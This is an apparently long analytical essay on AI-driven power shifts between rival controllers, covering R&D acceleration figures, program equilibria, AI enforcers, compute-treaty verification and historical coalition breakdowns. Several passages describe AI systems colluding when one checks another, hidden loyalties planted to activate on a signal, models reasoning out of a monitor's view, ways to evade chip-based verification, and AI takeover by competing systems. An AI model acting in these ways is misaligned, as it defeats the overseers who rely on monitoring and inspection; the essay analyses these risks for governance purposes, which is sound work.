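METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. This makes balanced growth harder, because the information that would reassure rivals could also help them catch up.

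METR compared Anthropic with its own past and did not measure its lead over other developers. If all developers double their pace, a three-month lead is still three months long but represents twice as much progress. If only one developer doubles its pace, its lead grows each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

The measurement also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices, and falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI had a similar doubling in 2024 and Anthropic had its own only in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same advance, the large-scale training of models to reason before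 they answer. If so, the lead passed from one company to the other, which is some evidence that rivals will keep up.

*Pretraining loss* is a different measure of progress. It is how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

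In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, which nobody had predicted from the number. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new pace and almost three years at the old one. A rival watching the figure could tell that something important was coming, but not whether it would be a weapon.

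OpenAI attributes most of the faster decline to years of research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) similarly suggests that two years of delayed improvements arrived together, which would make the new pace temporary. Even so, Pachocki thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

Pachocki also proposes that developers agree not to pass certain loss levels until they can understand and monitor AI better. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Shared limits would be a step towards balanced growth, but a company could keep to them and still pull ahead. Developers test loss on different text, and the measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to write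 code and solve scientific problems.

Even an AI company may not know when it has crossed a threshold, and a foreign government deciding whether to attack would have far less information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible in the private version of its report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had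 observed in current ones.

### From a better model to a decisive advantage

The gaps between leading models' test scores are small, but one release can widen them. Google's best model was only 5 points behind Anthropic's on the index described earlier. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Test scores are also a poor guide to how many copies a controller can run or what it could do with them.

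Hacking is closer to military power, and OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity emerged in its models once their loss fell below 0.8. These abilities would help a controller that had fallen behind sabotage the leader, as MAIM requires. But the leader might have better hackers, and could use them to fix its own security weaknesses and sabotage its rivals first.

None of these measurements shows whether a controller could defeat all its rivals with acceptable losses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two kinds of advantage. One would let a state subdue others while their nuclear deterrents still work. The other, a *strategic monopoly*, would remove those deterrents as well. To detect a monopoly, someone would have to know whether AI could overcome the obstacles Fearon describes to disarming a nuclear power, and how quickly factories could produce whatever that required.

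Forecasters disagree about how soon these questions will become urgent. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of the year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident.

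Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on tidy tests. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Progress also speeds up much less than work does. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineers 1.6 times as fast sped up AI progress by only 15–20%, since research also needs experiments, which require computers. METR's results show a similar but larger gap. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at around twelve times, while the models improved about twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but some loss of this kind is likely at every stage. A controller would face further losses in turning better models into weapons, then testing and mass-producing those weapons. Each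 of these steps gives rivals more time to notice and react, unless AI speeds up those steps too.

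## Whether AI can make promises binding between rivals

A controller that sees a rival pulling ahead can try to sabotage it, but both would often do better with a promise they could rely on. In the earlier example of shifting power, B attacks because nothing will stop A from cutting B's share once A is stronger. AI might make such promises reliable in four ways. The two sides could let their AI systems read each other's code, give control of their weapons to AI that refuses to break the agreement, build an enforcer AI together, or limit their computing power and check that both comply.

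### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two controllers, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate by leaving the other's data centres alone or defect by sabotaging them. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
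| A defects | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Defecting raises a controller's payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2, whatever the rival does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Each controller could instead hand the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The codes match, so each side gets 2. If A switches to a program that always defects, the codes no longer match, B's program defects too, and A gets 1. Any other change to A's code also makes B's program defect, so A gets at most 1.

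A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs, one for each side, where neither side can gain by replacing its own. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program back to 1984. The arrangement would solve the problem of Fearon's gunslingers, because B responds at the same moment that A betrays it and doesn't have to survive the betrayal first.

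Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection also remains stable. A can't get more than 1 against a program that always defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues prove more generally, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), that any stable pair of fixed choices in the original game stays stable when programs can read each other.

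### Cooperation between programs that differ

Exact matching is fragile because both programs defect if one side adds a harmless comment to its code. Programs that rivals write separately would never match.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) relaxes the requirement. A program can look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one or defect if it doesn't. Nobody can exploit such a program, as long as its rules of proof never prove anything false.

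It is less obvious what two copies of this program do when they meet, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate. Let X be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a proof of X exists, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The programs' own logic can therefore prove "if X is provable, then X is true." By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove this can also prove X, so both copies find a proof of X and cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

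A program could also run the other program and copy what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever unless each sometimes cooperates without running the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program of this kind can cooperate with one that searches for proofs. Programs can even cooperate based on a single number that measures how similar they are.

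Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which company built the other one. In their experiments, more cooperation was stable when transparency was higher, and more emerged as successful programs spread. They consider this dangerous because developers often rely on one AI system to check another, and the two might collude. The same trust would help controllers combine against outsiders.

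All these results assume that the program that B reads is the one that runs A's weapons. A could show B an honest program and secretly run a different one. The proofs also concern short programs with precise rules, whereas a large AI model consists of up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can prove how it will behave in a crisis.

Exact matching might be more practical for such models than proof, because both controllers could run the same model and comparing two files is easy. But a model's behavior also depends on its instructions, so two identical models told to serve different governments are not the same program. The controllers would also have to match the instructions and then check which model was connected to the missiles.

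### AI that refuses its owner's orders

A controller could instead bind itself through its own AI. Suppose A has promised B half of all future benefits. A trains an AI to make the payments and refuse any order to attack, lets B inspect the training, and puts its forces under the AI's control. A then gives up the ability to retrain or replace the AI. If A later wants to cut B's share to a tenth, it can't use its forces to do so because the AI controlling them will refuse to attack.

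Duclaux and colleagues note that company bylaws and national constitutions can serve as commitment devices, much as code can. But officials can reinterpret or ignore a constitution. An AI might be harder to persuade to do the same, if its training worked.

Anything A keeps outside the AI's control weakens the promise. Suppose the AI controls nine-tenths of A's forces and A secretly keeps the rest. If the hidden tenth doubles every six months, it will match the other nine-tenths in about 19 months. So besides refusing to attack, the AI must be able to stop A from rearming, which requires authority over A's factories and data centres.

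B would have to bind itself too, or it could attack an opponent that had promised not to strike first. The two could hand over their forces a tenth at a time, so that neither was badly exposed. A would still have to accept that its AI might refuse an order A considered purely defensive.

### What inspection of a model can show

Before relying on A's AI, B would want to know that the AI will keep the terms when A most wants to break them. *Interpretability* researchers try to find this out by studying what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work and now concentrates on safety research that may be useful within about 18 months. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not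 yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative, so an inspector who relied on it would see less of what newer models were doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

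Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had already given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes some disappointments from 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the concepts inside the same model got different results, and using the maps to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

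More encouragingly, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of the neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in one open-weight model have a single main job. Earlier research had suggested that models mix concepts together almost arbitrarily. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important result but doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved.

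Even with a complete list of what each neuron represents, B could not predict how the whole model would behave in a situation it had never met. Testing has a similar limit. If a model passes 1,000 varied tests without a failure, B can conclude only, with about 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than one case in 330. The case that matters most, in which A could really win everything, is also the hardest to stage convincingly. Researchers normally study models whose developers want the research to succeed, whereas A might have trained its model to pass B's inspection.

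### An enforcer that rivals build together

If rivals built an AI jointly, neither side would have to trust the other's AI. The controllers would agree on the terms, the training data and the code, train the system on computers they all monitor, and each test it independently before giving it their weapons. Consensus-1 in Veld's story and the weapons-holding AI in *freeing thucydides* are both enforcers of this kind.

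Building an AI jointly also gives every party a chance to plant a hidden loyalty in it. Suppose each of three controllers has a one in five chance of trying, and inspectors catch four out of five attempts. The chance that at least one hidden loyalty survives is then about 12%. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A rival would try to plant something much less visible that does nothing until a particular signal arrives.

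If the controllers did build a faithful enforcer, it might last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the strongest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), arguing that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The argument starts with preserving information. People forget or reinterpret what an agreement meant, but a computer can store an entire AI that understood the terms when they were signed. Eleven copies could be kept in different places, with the majority repairing any damaged ones each year. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption per year, most of them would be corrupted in the same year only about once in two billion years. Later generations could also ask a stored copy about new disputes.

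The institution must then carry out those goals. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they age, die and train successors who think differently. If AI does all the work, the institution can compare the AI systems with the stored original and restore any that have drifted. Finally, the institution has to survive attack. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

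This argument is about what is feasible, and it assumes the controllers have already struck their bargain and handed over their weapons. It also depends on giving the AI the intended goals at the start, because error correction would preserve a mistake or a hidden loyalty as reliably as the terms of the bargain.

An enforcer will also need new versions as weapons improve. If each new version has a 1% chance of carrying an undetected flaw or sabotage, the chance that at least one of fifty does is about 39%. The original could examine each new version, but it might not understand one far more capable than itself. Keeping the original design avoids the problem only if the enforcer can stop everyone else from inventing anything it couldn't handle.

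### Racing to commit first

An AI that can make promises binding can also make threats binding. Suppose A and B could split a prize of 100 equally, while a war would leave each with 15. Before they negotiate, A gives its weapons to an AI that will start a war unless A gets 80. Once B sees that nobody can change this, its best choice is to accept 20. By committing first, A gets 30 more than it would from an equal split.

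B can reason in the same way. If both build such an AI before learning what the other has done, the result is war.

| | B makes no threat | B threatens war unless it gets 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 50 and 50 | 20 and 80 |
| A threatens war unless it gets 80 | 80 and 20 | 15 and 15 |

AI safety researchers call this a *commitment race*. In the example, each side does better by threatening unless it thinks the other is more than 86% likely to threaten. If each threatens with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing its plan, and they go to war 73% of the time. If war were worth nothing to either side, each would threaten only 60% of the time, and the chance of war would fall to 36%.

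B could protect itself with an AI that accepts a demand for 80 only half the time and otherwise fights. A would then get 47.5 on average from making the demand, less than the 50 it could have had peacefully. This works only if A learns of the policy before making its threat, so B still has to commit early. Transparency helps whoever commits first, whether to share or to extort. Rivals who want to use these methods safely would do well to agree first that neither will install irreversible instructions until both have seen them.

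### Limits on computing power

The controllers could also agree to cap their computing power below the level at which one of them might pull ahead. This requires less trust in anyone's AI, because inspectors can count and monitor chips without understanding the models that run on them.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors must make sure that declared data centres follow the rules, that every new chip goes to a declared data centre, and that no existing chips stay hidden. At declared sites, shutting off the power is a reliable last resort. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require shutting off the power to any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the hardware stayed off.

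New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. One Dutch company makes all the machines for the most advanced lithography, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Hidden data centres are much harder to control. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that public sources link 15.7 million of them to an owner. They think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

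Satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it needs 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. These estimates assume no concealment. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place.

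How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit set on training runs. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above a fixed number of operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach those limits if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
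|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The strictest limits are therefore the easiest for a hidden site to break before anyone finds it.

Operators of declared sites can also cheat by disguising one kind of work as another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators in those tests weren't trying to fool it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a state could run its training slowly enough to look like ordinary use of a finished model. This might take twice as long or twice as many chips, which a government could well manage.

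Combining verification methods makes violations harder to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks on the chips, the equipment around them and the staff. Inspectors might record network traffic, rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result, and protect whistleblowers. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, a cheater would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a single trick or a corrupt official might defeat several layers at once.

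Inspection can also reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo suggests that the parties agree on a short list of facts to check and keep model weights and customer data private. Another approach is to let inspectors see more, on the grounds that rapid progress may make what they learn obsolete within months or a few years. That would not reassure a controller that expected a few months' lead to be decisive.

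### How ready the checks are

Ansari rates twenty hardware-based methods and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Inspectors could visit sites and measure power consumption today. Chips that count their own operations and report them need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become common. Even on the shortest schedule, they would become common later than many forecasts in the last section expect self-improving AI.

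Other research is more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, finds that some agreements can be checked with existing hardware, even on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers, even if the parties have no processor they both trust. The method would not reveal undeclared computers.

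Some designs would go beyond checking and make chips stop working unless they regularly received a licence approved by several governments. If three controllers all had to approve each licence, any one of them could shut down everybody's AI. If two votes were enough, two controllers could switch off the third's chips and then take what it owned.

Governments have barely started work on making AI promises binding. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency system to notify each other of serious AI incidents. It was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The American think tank IFP recommends using talks with China to prepare verification measures. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues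 (2026) say that verification methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

### When one breach wins everything

Checks that work for a modest treaty may fail completely when a successful cheater wins the world. In Forethought's example, two powers share 10,000 units equally. The table shows how likely a power must be to get caught before cheating stops being worthwhile. A cautious power here values resources logarithmically, and a risk-neutral power values them linearly.

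| Cheater ends up with, if not caught | If caught | Chance of being caught that deters a cautious power | Chance that deters a power indifferent to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 4,500 | 47% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 87% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 50% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 8% | 50% |

In the first row, cheating on a modest treaty brings a modest gain, and catching half of all violations is enough to deter it. In the second row, the penalty is the same but cheating can win everything, so inspectors must catch about nine violations in ten. A penalty that takes almost everything from the cheater would deter a cautious power even if inspectors caught only one violation in twelve.

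Somebody must be able to impose such a penalty, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. The inspectors would also have to find it in time. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. This makes sense only if the other parties discover a broken seal while they can still respond, before the cheater has won.

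Harsh penalties also make false alarms more dangerous. If monthly checks wrongly accuse an honest controller 1% of the time, that controller has about a 70% chance of at least one false accusation in ten years. Few controllers would accept an agreement under which they could lose everything because of one false alarm, and fewer still would let their rivals judge the evidence.

Even rare cheating could end the agreement. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody cheats successfully, the agreement has only an even chance of lasting 34 years. It could not survive its first violation, whereas a modest treaty can survive several because the parties can punish them and renegotiate.

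The importance of hidden chips depends on what the treaty restricts as well as on their number. A site with 100,000 hidden chips would have only about half a percent of the world's total. That would hardly affect the balance of power if the treaty only slowed everyone down, but if it stopped everyone else from doing advanced research, the hidden site might be the only place where anyone could make the decisive discovery. Public sources may not account for about a million chips, or about 5% of the total. In Veld's story, intelligence agencies hoped to leave no more than that share undiscovered.

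As with balanced growth, the problem is easier if no single breach is decisive. Controllers could keep their nuclear weapons until the enforcer had proved reliable, or set limits low enough that a cheater would need years to build something dangerous. But better algorithms reduce that time. At the loosest limit in the earlier table, a cheater with 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a cheater that waited three years would then need only about one more.

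## What victorious alliances and ruling groups have done in the past

Past victors had no enforcer AI, so they had to rely on treaties, arbitrators and their own armies to make their partners keep their agreements. In nearly half of the coalitions that have won wars since 1815, some members later fought each other.

### Wars between former allies

*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford, 2021) counts 26 winning coalitions since 1815. In 12 of them (46%), at least two members later went to war with each other. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 65%.

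The risk for any one pair of allies is lower than for the whole coalition, because a war between any two members counts toward the coalition's risk. If every pair is equally likely to fight, independently of the others, a 46% risk for the coalition means about 19% for each pair in a coalition of three and about 6% in a coalition of five. Former allies can also fight for reasons unrelated to the spoils. Japan was on the winning side in 1918, but its attack on Britain and the United States in 1941 had little to do with how the winners had divided Germany's colonies.

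Phillips and Wolford use a model of shifting power, like those of Fearon and Powell, to explain why some coalitions last. In their model, partners who fight each other risk losing what they won if the defeated enemy is still strong. Suppose a growing member would gain 20 by attacking its partner, but holds winnings of 60 that the old enemy might try to take back during the fighting. If the enemy has a 50% chance of succeeding, the member expects to lose 30 and doesn't attack. If a weaker enemy has only a 10% chance, the member expects to lose 6 and attacks.

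In the historical data, as in the model, shifts of power within a coalition were associated with a higher chance of war between its members only when the defeated side was not too powerful. A coalition that leaves outsiders helpless would therefore also remove a danger that had kept its members together. However, the pattern comes from only 26 coalitions, and victors who have beaten a strong enemy may keep the peace partly because they are exhausted.

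### Purges of the people who helped

Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, argue that dictators are more likely to purge a regime's first generation of leaders than later ones. They argue that the first generation is more of a threat because its members negotiated their positions from strength and have valuable connections to subordinates and to one another. The paper finds support for this in data on leading figures in 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020.

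Dictators tend to imprison these early partners instead of executing, exiling or dismissing them. An execution might provoke the rest of the elite, and a rival who stayed free could keep causing trouble. Even a dictator strong enough to purge a partner therefore has to consider how the others will react. A ruler with loyal automated forces would have less to fear from their reaction.

*Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2024) examines dictators who took power in a coup that changed the regime. People who have helped overthrow one ruler have shown they might overthrow another, so the new dictator gains by removing them. But removing those who command armed forces deprives the dictator of their help against threats from outside the regime.

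Victory could change this calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general lowers the chance that outsiders topple the dictator by 10 percentage points but has a 5% chance of launching a coup. The dictator is safer keeping the general. Once the regime has crushed the outsiders, the general may lower that chance by only 1 point while the chance of a coup is still 5%, so the dictator would be safer without the general. As with allied states, a threat from outsiders gives partners a reason not to turn on each other.

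Most dictators do not rely mainly on dramatic purges. Baturo and Olar (2026) find that they survive through more routine management of the elite than accounts centred on conflict suggest. This is a reason not to expect bloodshed every time, but a ruler can still remove a partner who has no independent power by quietly dismissing them. Nobody can dismiss a controller that has its own AI and weapons, so the research on purges applies better to factions inside one government than to rival states.

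### A treaty with an arbitrator

Averages hide what the victors had agreed and who could enforce it, and both varied a great deal in the following cases.

| Victors | What they won together | When they fought each other |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece | Most of Ottoman Europe, May 1913 | After one month |
| Two Sudanese generals | Full control of the government, October 2021 | After 18 months |
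| Germany and the Soviet Union | Poland, September 1939 | After 21 months |
| Russia, Prussia and Austria | Poland, 1772–95 | Prussia and Austria after 71 years, leaving aside the Napoleonic Wars |
| The United States and the Soviet Union | Victory over Germany and Japan, 1945 | No open war |

Of these cases, Bulgaria and Serbia had the most detailed agreement and the shortest peace. Both wanted Macedonia, which the Ottoman Empire still ruled. Their treaty of alliance, reproduced in Pollitecon's *Treaty Of Friendship And Alliance* (1912), includes a secret appendix on how to divide whatever they conquered. They would govern it jointly at first and divide it within three months of peace. Bulgaria would get the land in the east and Serbia the land in the north-west. For the land in between, Serbia promised to claim nothing beyond a line on a map, and Bulgaria agreed to accept that line as the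 border if the Tsar of Russia approved it. Russia would also make the final decision in any other dispute about the treaty.

The war then left the armies in positions that didn't match this deal. *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (Hall, 2014) describes how Bulgaria fought the main Ottoman army in Thrace while Serbia occupied most of Macedonia. Austria-Hungary stopped Serbia from taking the Adriatic port it wanted, so Serbia tried to keep more of Macedonia as compensation. Greece had never agreed to any division of Macedonia and intended to keep the parts it had occupied.

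Serbia also argued that Bulgaria had not met its obligations. The military agreement required Bulgaria to supply at least 200,000 men and Serbia 150,000. *The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe*, a partisan Serbian account, states that Serbia took over part of Bulgaria's duties in Macedonia and helped it besiege Adrianople. Serbia therefore wanted extra land, while Bulgaria insisted that the border had nothing to do with the military agreement. The treaty gave both positions some support, because it made the military agreement an integral part of the alliance but did not make either country's share of the land depend on what it contributed.

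Dymarski (2014) concludes, less charitably, that all three countries meant to take as much of Macedonia as they could, whatever the treaties said. If so, a clearer treaty would have made little difference without someone to enforce it.

Russia had the authority to decide the dispute but made only feeble attempts to mediate. It wanted both Serbia and Bulgaria as allies against Austria-Hungary, and a firm ruling could have driven one of them away. Meanwhile, Pollitecon's *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia* records that the two countries agreed to support each other's preferred borders, including those with Bulgaria. Bulgarian troops attacked both countries on the night of 29 June 1913, two months before the deadline for dividing the land.

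Romania and the Ottomans then invaded Bulgaria as well, and Bulgaria lost most of Macedonia. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the weaker members of a coalition may combine to expel the strongest. Greece and Serbia did combine against Bulgaria, a stronger partner, but Bulgaria started the war, apparently without foreseeing how many enemies it would face.

The quarrel helped one outsider, the Ottoman Empire, which still had an army and used it to recover Adrianople while its enemies fought each other. Civilians could not take advantage of the quarrel in this way. Tens of thousands died of disease and other causes, and Hall records deliberate atrocities in every theatre of the war. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Macedonian Muslims During the Balkan Wars* (1914), a witness from the town of Strumnitsa recalls that Bulgarian troops disarmed its Muslim inhabitants on arrival.

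### A merger that would have disarmed one partner

Sudan's two most powerful generals needed each other at first. After a popular uprising brought down the dictator Omar al-Bashir in 2019, they governed with a civilian prime minister. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led the army, and General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Trew recounts in *What is happening in Sudan?* that they staged a coup together in 2021 and went to war with each other in April 2023, mainly over plans to put the 100,000-strong RSF under army command.

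Hemedti could resist because his force did not depend on the army for money. During an earlier war in Darfur, he and his men seized the region's gold mines. According to RTVE's *Sudán, la guerra eterna* (2026), the income from the mines helped them turn a militia into the RSF.

A country with two armies is dangerous, but merging them creates a commitment problem. Under the plan to merge Sudan's armies, once Burhan commanded the RSF, Hemedti would have had no way to punish him for breaking a promise. In *freeing thucydides*, rivals give up their weapons to an enforcer that belongs to neither, whereas the Sudan plan would have given one rival's weapons to the other. Merging two controllers' AI systems would raise the same problem if one controller ended up in charge of the combined system.

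No outside power made the generals keep a bargain, and several are accused of helping them fight. Trew reports that, according to rights groups, evidence is mounting that the United Arab Emirates has financed the RSF. The Emirates deny this. The RSF accuses Egypt and Iran of backing the army. Until 2 December 2026, the Emirates also belonged to the American-led group trying to arrange a truce, according to The Rio Times' *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (2026).

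After more than three years of war, neither general has won, and their split has not made the civilians they removed from power any safer. CFR's *Civil War in Sudan* reports that the army has retaken the capital and the RSF controls much of Darfur. RTVE puts deaths from fighting, bombing, hunger and disease at 150,000 to 500,000. Almost 14 million people, about a quarter of the population, have fled their homes. A United Nations mission found "hallmarks of genocide" in the RSF's ethnically targeted killings. UN investigators have also accused the army and its allies of atrocities, which the army denies.

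### Two ways of dividing Poland

Agreed divisions can last much longer. Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of Poland in 1772, Russia and Prussia took more in 1793 without Austria, and all three divided the rest in 1795. No higher authority could enforce these deals, but each of the three had an army strong enough to make a war over Polish land unattractive. They also followed the diplomatic custom of compensation that Fearon describes.

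Polish resistance gave the three empires another reason to cooperate. When Poles rebelled against Russia in 1863, Prussia offered to help Russia because a successful rebellion might have spread to Prussia's own Polish lands. This fits Phillips and Wolford's finding that a common enemy can hold victors together, although here the enemy was a conquered people without a state.

Poland tried to divide its neighbours by allying with Prussia in 1790 for protection against Russia. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia did not help, and in 1793 it took a share of Poland. Poland did not regain independence until 1918. The long peace among the three empires did not benefit Poles, because it also preserved foreign rule over them.

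The division of 1939 was far less stable. Ke and colleagues cite it as an example of allies turning on each other after winning. Hitler and Stalin agreed in advance where their armies would stop, and the agreement worked while both were busy elsewhere. But defeating France in 1940 freed most of Germany's army to turn east. Hitler also wanted Soviet land far more than he wanted a reliable neighbour, and the agreement could not change that. Stalin ignored British warnings and was unprepared when Germany attacked in June 1941.

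### Rivals after 1945

The victors of the Second World War kept some of their promises to each other and broke others. Before Germany surrendered, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on the zones each would occupy. American troops advanced well beyond their zone, but in July 1945 they handed Saxony and Thuringia to the Soviets. Serbia had refused to hand over the land it had promised in Macedonia. One difference is that the Western powers got something in return almost immediately, because their troops could move into their sectors of Berlin.

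Stalin promised free elections in Poland, but the promise was not part of an exchange in which the Western powers could withhold something until he kept it. His army already occupied the country, and they could not have forced him to hold free elections without another war. The elections of 1947 were not free. Controllers dividing an outsider's data centres might do better to exchange them site by site than to accept promises about what happens later.

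The balance of power between the victors also shifted quickly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The logic of preventive war gave the Americans a reason to attack before then. They did not, partly because a war against the Soviet army in Europe would have been terrible even with an American monopoly on the bomb.

Once both had nuclear weapons, war became still less attractive. Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign policy think tank, argues that these weapons make leaders especially cautious about any step that might lead to nuclear war, and so discourage even conventional war between nuclear states. It adds that deterrence requires an implicit assurance that the other side won't suffer if it holds back. A controller that expects to be disarmed anyway, as in Karl Mueller's warning, lacks this assurance.

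The two strongest victors of 1945 avoided open war with each other, but wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, most of them Koreans and Vietnamese. Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions* traces both wars to the break-up of the victors' coalition. After its revolution, China, which had also been on the winning side in 1945, fought the United States in Korea, where Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. An armed balance can therefore protect the strongest controllers while they fight each other through weaker countries.

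### Conquerors who fought each other

The Spanish conquerors of the Americas fought each other even before the conquest was over. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to argue that AI systems could take over the world while competing fiercely with each other.

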